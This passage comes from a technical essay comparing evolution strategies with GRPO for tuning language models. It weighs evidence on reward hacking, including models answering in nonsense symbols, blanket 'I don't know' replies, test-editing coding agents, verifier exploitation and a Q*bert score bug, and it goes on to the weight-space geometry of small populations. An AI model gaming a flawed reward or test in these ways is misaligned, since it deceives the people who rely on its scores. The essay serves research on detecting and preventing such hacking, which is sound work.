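Hacking here means answering in nonsensical symbols, which a larger β prevented. ES had no penalty at all and still answered in words.

The closest comparison is between ES with a σ of 0.0015 and GRPO with a β of 0.0167. Their rewards differ by only 16 characters per answer, which is well within the variation between runs, but ES has about half the KL divergence. With four runs each, that difference of 0.78 could still be chance, since its standard error is 0.42. The other ES setting is stronger evidence for ES, with a KL divergence of only 0.274 at a slightly lower reward. Further GRPO runs at lower learning rates also favor ES, because the GRPO models that stayed this close to the original mostly scored below 0.8. So ES probably shortened the answers with less change to the model's output on these questions than GRPO. But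 eight short questions can't show whether the model got worse at other tasks, and Abdi and colleagues report that ES damages earlier skills.

The evidence on hacking is weaker. Qiu and colleagues left hacked models out of the results, so the rows for β = 0 and β = 0.01 cover only runs without hacking, and the paper doesn't say how many there were. They argue that ES avoided hacking despite getting about as much reward as GRPO did at these two settings, but this compares ES only with GRPO runs that didn't hack. A thoroughly hacked model would score far higher than any model in the table. Answering every test question with two random symbols would miss the reference length by 1.1 characters on average and score 0.9994.

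A correct one-word answer gets a reward of 1, so the hack on this task scores no higher than an honest answer. The hacks that worry developers usually do score higher. For example, a coding agent that can't fix a bug but can edit the tests will get more reward by editing them. The length task therefore shows which of two equally rewarded solutions a method reaches, but not whether it would avoid a hack with a higher reward.

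ES was also tested in only 12 runs, four seeds at each of three noise scales. If ES hacked in 22% of runs on average, all 12 runs would still be free of hacking about one time in twenty. The forum post *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, which discusses the first version of the paper, mentions "a couple of examples" of hacking by ES, although the paper reports none.

### How much steadier the ES runs were

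Qiu and colleagues report that the standard deviation of GRPO's reward was 15.5 times that of ES. This figure matches the largest GRPO deviation in the table (0.062) divided by the smallest ES deviation (0.004). For the two settings with the most similar rewards, the ratio is 0.038/0.008, or about 4.8.

Four runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the results follow a normal distribution, the ratio of 4.8 has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 19. ES was therefore probably steadier on this task, but its advantage could be modest or very large. For KL divergence, the ratio between the same two settings is 3.8, and its interval just includes 1.

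The GRPO results also look noisy in other ways. The KL divergence in the table rises as β goes from 0 to 0.0167, although a stronger penalty should lower it. Leaving out the hacked runs may have contributed to the rise. The table also lacks β = 0.0278, one of the ten values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1. Its average reward presumably fell short of 0.85, even though the values on either side passed.

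The learning rate is one possible cause of the variation between GRPO runs. At 0.000002 and 0.000003, rewards stayed close to the original model's, and only higher rates made real progress within 1,000 iterations. Large steps based on two prompts could make any method erratic. A lower rate with more iterations might have given steadier GRPO runs, but the experiments didn't include this.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to RL's sampling at every token, which makes its gradient estimates more variable as answers get longer. But this explanation should be weaker for a task that teaches the model to write very short answers, because by the end of a successful run a typical answer is only a few tokens long.

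In older experiments, ES results varied widely between runs, which suggests that the method isn't inherently stable. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks of 1.7 million weights on eight Atari games, with three runs per game. They used a basic evolution strategy from the 1970s, which scores 798 altered copies of the network and moves the weights to a weighted average of the best 50. On Q*bert, the three runs ended with average scores of 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. They also ran their own version of the algorithm of Salimans and colleagues, which averaged 4,617, 1,306 and 714 in its three runs on Beam Rider. The paper lists high variance between runs among its main findings. Mania and colleagues also found high variance between runs when they used random search on simulated robots.

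Those networks started from random weights, whereas every tuning run starts from the same trained model. Sharing a starting point should by itself make tuning steadier, but it helps GRPO as much as ES. The 2018 results therefore don't contradict the table above, but they make it unlikely that adding noise to the weights guarantees steady results on other tasks.

### Why ES might hack less

No optimiser can remove a loophole from a reward. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward that a model π earns from the scorer, and $J^*(\pi)$ the average it would earn from a perfect scorer. The pair of rewards is hackable within a set of models if the set contains two models with

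$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi')$$

Changing from π to π′ then looks like progress but makes the model worse. The definition does not depend on the training method. ES and GRPO adjust the weights of the same network, so either could reach any hacked model that the other could. ES can therefore be safer only if its search is less likely to reach one.

Qiu and colleagues give three reasons why ES might be less prone to reward hacking than RL. First, ES raises the average score of a whole region of weight space. Second, a hacked model usually has few high-scoring neighbours, so the region around it has a low average score. Third, RL samples every token separately, so it has more chances to find a single action that earns an undeserved reward.

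The claim about regions follows from the mathematics, but its practical importance depends on σ, because ES follows the ordinary gradient when σ is small enough. A commenter on *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies* raised this objection and later accepted that a larger σ changes the objective, but still doubted that it would reduce hacking in general. If smoothing protects ES from hacking, hacking should appear as σ shrinks while the learning rate stays fixed. The length experiment can't test this because it changed σ and the learning rate together.

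Even a lone hacked copy can strongly influence one update. Suppose one of 30 copies hacks the score and the other 29 all score the same. The hacked copy's z-score is $\sqrt{29}$, or about 5.4, however high its raw score. With a learning rate of half of σ, the update moves the weights about 9% of the way towards that copy. The next 30 copies get fresh noise, so the hack survives only if this partial step makes it more common. The hack's width therefore matters, as the argument requires.

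The size of the hack's score also matters. Suppose weights that don't hack the reward score 0.6, as do all their neighbours. Around a setting that does hack it, a share $q$ of the neighbours also hack and score 1, and the rest break down and score 0.2. The average around the hack is $q + 0.2(1 - q)$, which exceeds 0.6 once $q$ is above one half. If the hack scores 10 instead of 1, the average exceeds 0.6 once just over 4% of the neighbours also hack.

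#### Are hacks really narrow?

The best evidence for the claim about neighbours comes from an RL study that doesn't use ES, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that reward hacking often corresponds to a sharp peak in the scorer's ratings. They add a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, which steers training away from places where the reward changes steeply with the weights.

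Their theory first links flat regions of weight space to answers whose scores don't jump. It then assumes that true quality changes gradually between similar answers, by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If a scorer gives two nearly identical answers very different ratings, at least one rating must be wrong. Let $P$ be the share of answer pairs that lie within a distance δ of each other but have scores more than $K$ apart, where $K$ is larger than $L\delta$. With $s$ as the logistic function, which turns a score difference into a probability of being preferred, the scorer's excess prediction loss is at least

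$$2\,\big(s(K) - s(L\delta)\big)^2\, P$$

For example, suppose true quality differs by at most 0.5 between such answers, but the scorer separates 10% of all pairs by more than 2. The excess loss is then at least 0.013. A policy that produces fewer of these pairs avoids this part of the scorer's error.

In one experiment, Ackermann and colleagues tuned a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics problems. A larger model, which was given the correct answers, judged its responses. Under ordinary training, the gradient grew just as the model began to exploit the judge's errors, and the true reward collapsed. With the gradient penalty, the true reward did not collapse.

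This makes it quite plausible that some hacks are narrow. But the theory assumes continuous actions with a measurable distance between them, and covers only errors that show up as sharp peaks. Ackermann and colleagues state that they do not show whether the penalty keeps a model out of flat regions where the scorer is wrong. Their method is also a form of RL, so if flatness protects against hacking, RL can have that protection too.

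Flat hacks are easy to think of. If a scorer gives long answers higher scores, a slight change to a long-winded model will usually produce another long-winded model that scores about as well. The same goes for a model that agrees with whatever the user believes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists wordiness and flattery among the usual results of optimising a flawed reward too hard. In general, the simpler a hack is to represent, the more neighbouring models should share it.

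A language model that Park and colleagues trained with ES has already learned a hack of this kind, answering "I don't know" to everything. Noise in the weights did not prevent this, probably because a blanket refusal is a simple behaviour that survives small changes. In the length task, by contrast, the model had to replace ordinary words with symbols that it would almost never write.

#### What token sampling can find

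The rest of the argument works well for hacks like the nonsense symbols. Suppose the original model starts one answer in 10,000 with a symbol that leads to a very short reply. GRPO would sample it about six times in 60,000 answers even if the model never changed, and each time the update would raise the probability of those tokens. ES uses greedy decoding, so a symbol appears only if the noise makes it the most likely token. A copy that raises the symbol's probability from 0.01% to 10% still answers in words, so the increase does not improve its score.

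Other hacks require many tokens that fit together, so a model can't find them by chance through a single token. For example, a model writes a program that looks up the expected outputs instead of computing them because that whole pattern has become likely. ES could even have an advantage in finding exploits that require repeating the same trick, because one altered copy of the model behaves consistently throughout an attempt.

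Reward hacking also happens without a policy gradient. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, models over-optimise flawed rewards in much the same way under RL, direct preference optimisation (which learns from pairs of better and worse answers) and selection at the time of use. Selection means generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score, which leaves the weights unchanged. The survey describes the gap between the measured and the true reward as growing with the strength of optimisation, which suggests that this strength matters more than the algorithm.

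Qiu and colleagues' broader explanation is that noise in the weights smooths out a jagged reward, but they present this as a hypothesis that still lacks direct evidence.

### Exploits that evolution has found

The Q*bert score of 263,242 came from a bug. In this game, a character hops around a pyramid of platforms. The network completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The game didn't move on to the next level, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't know why this happened.

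They tested the same weights in 30 games that differed only in their opening moments. The trick failed in 22 of them, giving low scores, and the large average comes from the other eight. This shows that ES can find and keep an exploit that fails most of the time. The exploit is fragile to changes in the game, but the test didn't vary the weights, so nobody knows how many neighbouring weights could also trigger the bug. The algorithm used only the ranking of the scores, so a score of a million points had no more influence than any other first-place score.

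ES also found a less spectacular exploit in Q*bert. The network lured an enemy to the edge of the pyramid and jumped off, and the enemy followed. The network lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points to win it back, so it repeated the cycle instead of finishing the level.

The case counts as reward hacking even though the researchers asked only for a high score, because the same is true of most reward hacking, including the nonsense symbols. It refutes any claim that ES is immune to hacking, but it doesn't show which method hacks more, because nobody ran RL under the same conditions. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do describe learning to exploit the environment as one of the ways in which ES differs from traditional RL.

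Evolutionary search has a long record of reward hacking. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from over 50 researchers and sorts them into four groups. One group covers scores that failed to capture what the experimenter wanted, and another covers bugs that evolution found and used. In one case, solutions evolved to control a braking system for landing aircraft exploited an error in the simulator's calculation of force. Hodjat and Miikkulainen, who co-wrote the 2025 paper on ES, also contributed to the collection.

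These stories are weaker evidence against the argument about neighbours than the Q*bert example is. Many come from algorithms that select and copy individual winners, without averaging over a region of weights. They were also picked as the best anecdotes from 90 submissions, so they don't show how often evolution leads to reward hacking.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

The 2026 preprints seem to include no independent test of ES with a learned reward model or on coding tasks with exploitable tests. One of the closest, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), includes an evolutionary search on hackable rewards, but that search evolves written strategies without changing the model's weights.

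A decisive test needs a flawed scorer that scores a hack higher than a legitimate solution, plus a true score that training never uses. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) is a good template for the RL half of the test. The study used GRPO to train models against a flawed verifier, a checker that accepts or rejects each answer. Before this training, 56.2% of the answers the verifier accepted were wrong and exploited the flaw. After training on only 320 sampled answers, the verifier accepted 99.4% of test answers, up from 69.5%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The results moved in the same direction for all five seeds.

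Running ES from the same starting model would test the claim about neighbours on its own. That model already hacks often, so neither method needs luck to find the hack, and only a shortage of good neighbours could hold ES back. A second version should start from a model that almost never hacks, to test whether token sampling makes the hack easier to discover. Countdown would be a convenient task because ES is known to learn it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of which flaws RL learns to exploit in model judges, cites a testbed for reward hacking called Countdown-Code.

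The comparison should be made both at equal training reward and after equal numbers of answers, since a method that has learned less will usually have hacked less. It should vary σ and the learning rate separately, include GRPO with a tuned KL penalty and with a gradient penalty, and report every run, whether or not hacking occurred. Four seeds would be too few, because if GRPO hacked in half of its runs and ES in a tenth, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 20 runs of each.

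When no exact check exists, a stronger judge can substitute for the true score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the verifier used in training with a panel of stronger judges, on 300 test prompts per subject at every 25th iteration. With a weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. With a stronger verifier, the training reward and the panel's scores stayed close, but the panel still rejected between 15% and 28% of the items that the verifier had newly credited. The same measurement on ES would show whether its reward gains are more genuine than those from reinforcement learning.

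A test that needs much less compute could come first. A commenter on *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies* suggested measuring the reward around hacked solutions. On the length task, this means making 1,000 noisy copies of each GRPO model that learned to write symbols, and comparing their scores with those of noisy copies of a model that did not learn the hack. With one greedy answer to each of the eight test questions, that is 8,000 answers per model, about an eighth of a training run. The next step would be to continue training the hacked models with ES. If their noisy copies score badly, ES should move away from the hack without an added penalty. If the copies keep writing symbols and getting the full reward, the noise will not push ES away from the hack, and ES must have avoided it on this task only because it never found it.

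## Why a population of 30 can be enough

Qiu and colleagues more than doubled a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on Countdown using 30 copies of the model per update, even though an update from so few copies is within a hundredth of a degree of perpendicular to the gradient. The MNIST experiments suggest that even a 4% correlation with the gradient would take about 21 million copies.

Since early 2026, researchers have proposed several explanations. The score may depend on only a few directions in weight space, random movement along the other directions may do little harm, or good weights may be so common near a pretrained model that a few random guesses will include some. The evidence is strongest for the second explanation, which requires most directions to be nearly flat.

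### Few directions that matter

The idea that tuning is a low-dimensional problem is older than the recent work on ES. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied ordinary fine-tuning with backpropagation. One can write the tuned weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

where $\theta_0$ is the pretrained model, $z$ is a short list of adjustable numbers, and $P$ is a fixed random matrix that spreads them over all the weights. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of $z$ at which tuning $z$ alone works about as well as tuning every weight. Aghajanyan and colleagues found it to be very low for common pretrained models. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, cite an extreme recent case in which a model learned mathematical reasoning through only 13 adjustable numbers.

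A low intrinsic dimension means solutions are plentiful, since even a small random slice through weight space contains one. But ES adds noise to every weight, so the noise outside that slice must also be harmless.

This depends on curvature. Let $Q$ be the matrix of downward curvatures, so that moving the weights by δ costs $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top Q\,\delta$ in score on top of any gain or loss from the slope. The worst-case bound assumed that all $d$ directions curve as sharply as the sharpest one, whose curvature is $L$. Without that assumption, an estimate $\hat g$ averaged over $N$ copies satisfies

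$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat g^\top Q\, \hat g\big] \le L\,\lVert g \rVert^2 \left(1 + \frac{r+1}{N}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\text{tr}(Q)}{L}$$

Here $\text{tr}(Q)$ is the sum of all the curvatures, and $r$ is the effective rank, the number of equally sharp directions that would give the same sum. If $r = d$, this bound is the same as the old one. If $r = 100$, 30 copies are guaranteed to make more than a fifth of the progress of an exact gradient step. Malladi and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for MeZO, in which the slowdown depends on $r$ instead of $d$. Because the bound assumes that $r$ is small, it isn't evidence that $r$ is small in real language models.

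Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, propose that the score curves sharply in a few directions and is flat in many others. Qiu is a co-author, and the work comes partly from his laboratory at Cognizant, an IT company. The team tested for effects that this pattern should produce, but didn't measure the curvatures directly.

The main test used 240 altered copies of each Qwen2.5 chat model from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, scored on school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-C) and a pronoun test (WinoGrande). With a σ of 0.0003, the improvement of the best of $N$ random copies over the original rose quickly at first as $N$ grew, then flattened at around 30 to 40 copies for every model size.

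The result is useful, but it's weak evidence for low-dimensional curvature. On a perfectly straight slope, half of all random changes raise the score in any number of dimensions, so finding a better copy among 30 is easy even without low-dimensional curvature. In high dimensions, only a small part of each change is useful, but this test doesn't measure how small. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the flattening is also expected from taking a maximum. For normally distributed scores, the best of 10 averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 30 averages 2.0 and the best of 100 averages 2.5. Part of the improvement is also luck, because the test used the same prompts to pick the best copy and to score it.

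Their other test concerns a pattern in which the training reward rises, peaks and then falls while the settings stay the same. They saw it with both ES and GRPO on a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on 100 mathematics problems. To explain it, they model the area around a peak as a bowl turned upside down, with a few sharply curved directions and many nearly flat ones. If $x$ is the distance from the peak along a direction with curvature λ, each update does

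$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \alpha\lambda)\,x_t + \alpha\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}\,\varepsilon_t$$

The sharp directions settle quickly and produce the early gains, while the flat ones slowly fill up with noise.

The variance of $x$ settles at about $\alpha\sigma^2/(2N\lambda)$. This lowers the score by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda$ times that, or $\alpha\sigma^2/(4N)$, which doesn't depend on the curvature $\lambda$. A nearly flat direction therefore eventually lowers the score as much as a sharp one, but takes about $1/(\alpha\lambda)$ updates to do so. A run of a few hundred updates can finish before most of this loss occurs. For longer runs, Liang and colleagues suggest stopping early, adding copies or reducing the noise.

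### Progress when every copy is worse

ES can keep improving the central model even when almost none of the copies beat it, which would be surprising if ES worked by finding better copies and moving towards them. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, another study from the Cognizant laboratory. They tuned Qwen2.5 7B on Countdown and on 4 × 4 Sudoku for 500 iterations, with the usual 30 copies and a σ of 0.001, and scored every copy on all 800 training problems. At the start, many copies beat the central model. Partway through training, the share that did so fell to almost zero, yet the central model kept improving.

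The same thing happened with OLMo 2, another 7-billion-weight model, and with a 60,000-weight network that learned MNIST from random initial weights. The effect therefore doesn't require a pretrained language model.

A population of 30 can be enough mainly because the averaged update stays much closer to the centre than the copies do. In a 7-billion-weight model, a typical copy is $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, or about 84, from the centre, while the update moves the centre only about 7.6. Losses from curvature grow with the square of the distance, so the update loses about 1/120 as much to curvature as a typical copy does.

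To see where the gain comes from, split each noise vector into a component $u_i$ along the gradient and a sideways remainder. Relative to the central model, copy $i$ scores

$$R_i - R(\theta) = \sigma \lVert g \rVert u_i \;-\; \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\varepsilon_i^\top Q\,\varepsilon_i \;+\; \xi_i$$

The terms are the slope, the curvature and the fine jaggedness of the reward. Greedy decoding makes each score repeatable, but a tiny change to the weights can change a token, which can change a few answers. Dailey and colleagues plotted accuracy along a random line through weight space and found that much of the variation occurs at scales far smaller than one perturbation. They therefore treat this fine variation as random measurement noise with standard deviation $\sigma_\xi$.

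The average curvature loss, $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\text{tr}(Q)$, is common to all the copies, and ES removes it by subtracting the mean score. In high dimensions, random noise vectors also have almost exactly the same length, to within about one part in 100,000 here, so no copy has an advantage from having moved less. What remains is the spread of the scores:

$$\sigma_R^2 = \sigma^2\lVert g \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^4}{2}\,\text{tr}(Q^2) + \sigma_\xi^2$$

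Only the first part of this comes from the slope. The correlation between a copy's score and its movement along the gradient is therefore $\rho = \sigma\lVert g \rVert/\sigma_R$. When ES multiplies each noise vector by its z-score and averages, the useful parts add up to $\alpha\rho$ along the gradient, however many copies there are. The sideways parts partly cancel and leave a movement of length $\alpha\sqrt{d/N}$. Leaving out smaller terms, the expected change in score is

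$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta R] \approx \underbrace{\alpha\rho\lVert g \rVert}_{\text{gain from the slope}} - \underbrace{\frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\,\text{tr}(Q)}_{\text{loss from sideways noise}}$$

The number of weights affects this formula only through $\text{tr}(Q)$. Adding a billion flat directions would make the update point further from the gradient without hurting the score. Low-dimensional curvature and harmless noise are therefore the same explanation, since noise does no harm in directions where the score is flat.

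Suppose the copies score 6 percentage points below the central model on average, and the slope gives a gain of 0.12 points per update. With 30 copies, the loss is 6/120, or 0.05 points, so the net gain is 0.07 points, about the average gain per update in the 7-billion-weight Qwen run on Countdown. The net gain is 0.02 points with 15 copies, 0.095 with 60, and 0.115 with 300, so adding more copies soon helps very little.

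Dailey and colleagues measured this levelling-off directly. At checkpoints from the Sudoku run, they drew 30 separate updates for each population size and scored the results. The average improvement rose with the population and then flattened at about 30 copies.

A population of 30 is enough for the learning rate α that Qiu and colleagues chose, but the number is not a property of the model, because the loss also depends on α. In the example above, halving both the population and the learning rate halves the gain and the loss, so 15 copies make exactly as much progress per answer as 30. 300 copies could support a learning rate ten times higher, as long as the step doesn't overshoot along the gradient itself. The appendix to *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* shows more generally that, with the best learning rate for each population, the gain per update grows in proportion to $N$.

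#### Why the noise shouldn't be smaller

A smaller σ would produce more copies that beat the centre. Dailey and colleagues tried values of 0.0001 and 0.00025 on Sudoku and got more winning copies but much slower learning. At short distances, the slope changes the score so little that the jaggedness hides it, and at long distances differences in curvature hide it. Dividing $\sigma_R^2$ by $\sigma^2$ shows the two effects pulling against each other, and minimising the sum gives the best noise scale:

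$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma^2} = \lVert g \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\text{tr}(Q^2) + \frac{\sigma_\xi^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \sigma_\xi \sqrt{\frac{2}{\text{tr}(Q^2)}}$$

If token flips on different problems are independent, scoring 16 times as many problems cuts $\sigma_\xi$ to a quarter and halves the best σ. In a test of several values of σ on Sudoku, performance after 300 iterations was lower at both ends of the range than in the middle.

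At the best σ, it is normal for every copy to score below the centre. If the slope is weak and the curvature is spread equally over $k$ directions, the average copy scores about $\sqrt{k}/2$ standard deviations of the copies' scores below the centre. With only 36 such directions, the gap is 3 standard deviations, and in about 96% of populations of 30 no copy beats the centre. Every copy scoring below the centre therefore fits well with the idea that few directions matter.

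Two further tests support this account. Dailey and colleagues scored 300 noise directions at several distances from the centre. A direction's relative score at a large distance usually correlated with its score at a small one, even where every distant copy scored worse than the centre. When they replaced the averaged update with the single best copy's direction, shrunk to the same length, the model still improved, but more slowly. The formulas predict this, because the best of 30 directions contains about 37% as much useful movement as the average at equal length.

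*Hyper-ES* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from similar geometry. It proves that random perturbations of a large model are almost at right angles to the best direction, and that the useless movement accumulates. It calls direct ES "ineffective and unstable" at this scale. Both lemmas can be true, but the harm they imply depends on curvature, and Qiu and colleagues' results contradict the claim that direct ES is ineffective. Instability is a more reasonable worry, since useless movement also drives the late fall in reward that Liang and colleagues describe.

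*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning damages safety training, proves that the expected damage from a step in a random direction depends on the average curvature over all the weights, which is tiny if most directions are flat. It also shows that real fine-tuning updates don't behave this way, because they aren't random. This result suits ES better, because the part of an ES update that doesn't follow the reward is close to random, but it doesn't cover the small part that does follow the reward.

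### Good weights near the pretrained model

Gan and Isola, who work at MIT, explain the success of small populations differently. They define the solution density as the probability that a random change to the weights raises the score $s$ by at least a margin $m$:

$$\delta(m) = P\big[s(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\big]$$

Gan and Isola made 500 altered copies of each Qwen2.5 chat model, using a σ of 0.005. On GSM8K, the share that matched or beat the original rose from 0% at 0.5 billion weights to 64% at 32 billion. On Countdown, it rose from 8% to 60%. The share that improved by at least 5% also grew with model size. Gan and Isola use the term "thickets" for neighbourhoods dense with good copies.

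Using one σ for all sizes makes the trend harder to interpret, because a small network may tolerate less noise. Liang and colleagues found copies that improved the score at every size they tested, down to 0.5 billion weights, as long as σ was small enough.

If good weights are dense, guessing should work. Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, makes 5,000 altered copies of the model with a σ between 0.001 and 0.003, scores each once on 200 training problems and keeps the best 50. These 50 models then vote on the answer to each new question. RandOpt never updates the weights. The table gives the percentage of Countdown puzzles solved.

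| Model | Untuned | GRPO | ES | ES, 50 votes | RandOpt, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 11.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.7 | 27.5 | 44.2 | 39.7 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 61.9 | 58.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B, chat | 64.8 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 75.6 | 85.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 9.8 | 28.8 | 26.0 | 23.6 | 30.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 62.5 | 63.6 |

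Guessing does remarkably well, but the comparison makes it look better than it is. RandOpt uses 50 answers per question, so the fairest comparison is with ES using 50 votes, which RandOpt beats on four of the six models. Keeping only the best guess worked much worse. The GRPO column also has a familiar problem, because GRPO left Llama 3.1 8B slightly worse than before training, whereas Qiu and colleagues reached between 47% and 51% with GRPO on the same model and task.

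Some of the improvement that the guesses find is also only in formatting. Gan and Isola broke down RandOpt's newly correct answers on GSM8K for the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, using a strict checker that rejects answers in the wrong format. Newly correct answers to questions that the original model had solved but formatted wrongly made up 19.0% of the test set, and those to questions it had got wrong made up 12.3%. GRPO's gains were also partly due to formatting.

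The good copies are mostly specialists, which improve on one task and get worse on others. Gan and Isola reproduced this in a toy network that predicts the next point on a curve. After training on many types of curve, random changes to its weights produced many different continuations, some of them right for any given test. Without training, small changes did almost nothing. After training on straight lines only, the network already predicted lines almost perfectly, so random changes did not improve it.

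A high density doesn't guarantee that a practical search will pick the right copies. In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař searched for good versions of Qwen2.5 7B on four sets of Countdown puzzles. He compared ordinary perturbations with ones restricted to fewer dimensions, choosing the best copies before seeing the test results. The restricted search won on two sets and lost on two, and the outcome depended on how he chose the copies.

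### Why the two findings seem to conflict

In one study nearly every copy is worse than the original, and in the other more than half can be as good or better. Both studies include Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, so the task can't be the main reason for the difference. Gan and Isola used five times as much noise per weight when they measured density, which should have produced the opposite difference.

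The stage of training explains most of the conflict. Gan and Isola measured density only around models that hadn't yet been tuned on the task, while Dailey and colleagues also measured it during tuning. Around their untuned model, larger perturbations spread the scores out but hardly changed the average, so a good share of the copies beat the original. By iteration 100, larger perturbations clearly lowered the average, and by iteration 500 the Sudoku copies at a σ of 0.001 scored several standard deviations below the centre.

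An untuned model may write its answers in the wrong format or use a poor strategy, and many random changes will fix one of these problems by chance. After 100 updates, ES has probably made the easy improvements, and a random change is more likely to break something. Gan and Isola allow for this when they suggest that further improvement may require leaving the thicket, the region where good weights are common, for one where they could again be rare.

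The size of the test set also matters, because with few problems some copies beat the centre by luck. Dailey and colleagues found that the paradox was stronger with larger batches.

A thicket can therefore explain why the first updates succeed so easily, but not the hundreds that follow.

### When ES reduces to gradient ascent

Dailey and colleagues' formulas describe a smooth hill with some jaggedness added. Sarkar and colleagues' theorems compare the exact ES gradient on such a hill, with infinitely many copies, to the ordinary gradient as the number of weights $d$ grows. The difference shrinks in proportion to $(\sigma\sqrt{d})^a$, where $a$ is at most 1 and depends on how smoothly the gradient changes, so σ must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$. The reward must be smooth within some fixed distance of the current weights but may have jumps elsewhere.

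The factor $\sqrt{d}$ appears because a perturbation has length $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. If $\sigma$ stayed fixed as the model grew, the perturbed copies would be further from the original model and eventually leave the smooth region.

Sarkar and colleagues also worked out what is left over when σ is too large, using cubic functions. For these, the ES gradient is

$$\nabla R(\theta) + \nabla\left[\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\text{tr}\,\nabla^2 R(\theta)\right]$$

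The second term comes from the difference between the copies' average score and the central model's, and it pushes the weights towards flatter regions. It can grow as fast as $\sigma^2 d$. If σ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$ as $d$ grows, the term vanishes and ES becomes gradient ascent. If σ shrinks at exactly that rate, some of the term remains, and if σ shrinks more slowly, the term grows without limit on some smooth functions. ES can therefore move the weights towards plateaus only to the extent that its update differs from the gradient.

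The σ of 0.001 used in practice is 84 times $1/\sqrt{d}$ for a 7-billion-weight model, but this doesn't put ES in the regime where updates blow up. The theorem uses a scale where the weight vector has a length of around 1, and the weight vectors of real models are much longer. If a typical weight is about 0.02, the vector has a length of about 1,700, and the perturbation's length is 5% of that.

The reward gives a stronger reason than the size of σ to doubt that ES follows the ordinary gradient. With greedy decoding and a right-or-wrong checker, that gradient is zero almost everywhere, so ES would stop learning if it only followed that gradient. It needs perturbations large enough to change some answers.

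#### The smoothing hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues' claim that weight noise smooths out a jagged reward is therefore plausible at the σ they use. The most direct evidence so far comes from the Sudoku tests, which show fine jaggedness in the reward and faster learning when the noise is large enough to span it.

A population of 30 samples the reward at 30 points rather than calculating a smoothed reward, so the jaggedness at each point adds noise to the update. Larger perturbations help because the differences in reward due to the slope grow with distance, while the jaggedness stays about the same.

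It's also unclear whether this kind of smoothing leads ES to flat regions, as the argument about reward hacking requires. In Dailey and colleagues' model, the curvature is the same everywhere, so nothing pushes ES towards flatter regions, yet the model still accounts for most of what they observed. There are even hints of the opposite in their measurements. As training went on, the centre's score rose more than the scores of copies perturbed at the training σ. That could be because a model that solves more puzzles has more solved puzzles to lose. Either way, an ES-tuned model can earn a reward that few of its neighbours share.

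### Do larger models need larger populations?

The evidence so far suggests that larger models don't need larger populations. Ba and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 chat models on GSM8K with populations of 8, 16, 32 and 64. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, kept improving only with 32 or more copies, and with 8 or 16 its reward declined later in training. For the models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, the reward curves for 16, 32 and 64 copies stayed close together.

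Ability may matter more here than size. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that ES learns nothing from an update in which the noise makes no difference to any score. Suppose the two copies in a mirrored pair get the same score with probability $q$. The chance that at least one of $N$ pairs differs is $1 - q^N$, so making this chance at least $1 - \delta$ takes

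$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln q}$$

If 90% of pairs tie, it takes 29 pairs to have a 95% chance of getting any signal. With a reward that changes continuously, such as the probability of the correct answer, ties almost never happen, so one pair is enough to get a signal. Right-or-wrong rewards produce ties mainly when the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds, or when the batch is small. A weak model that solves one puzzle in a thousand would need more copies than a strong one, regardless of its size.

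Pretraining seems to be the main reason a small population can be enough. Sarkar and colleagues used ES to train a small language model from random weights, with populations of up to 1,048,576, and found that this needed large populations. Random guessing also fails without pretraining. In their ICML abstract, Gan and Isola say that good weights are rare around "smaller or insufficiently trained models"; the earlier version mentioned only small models.

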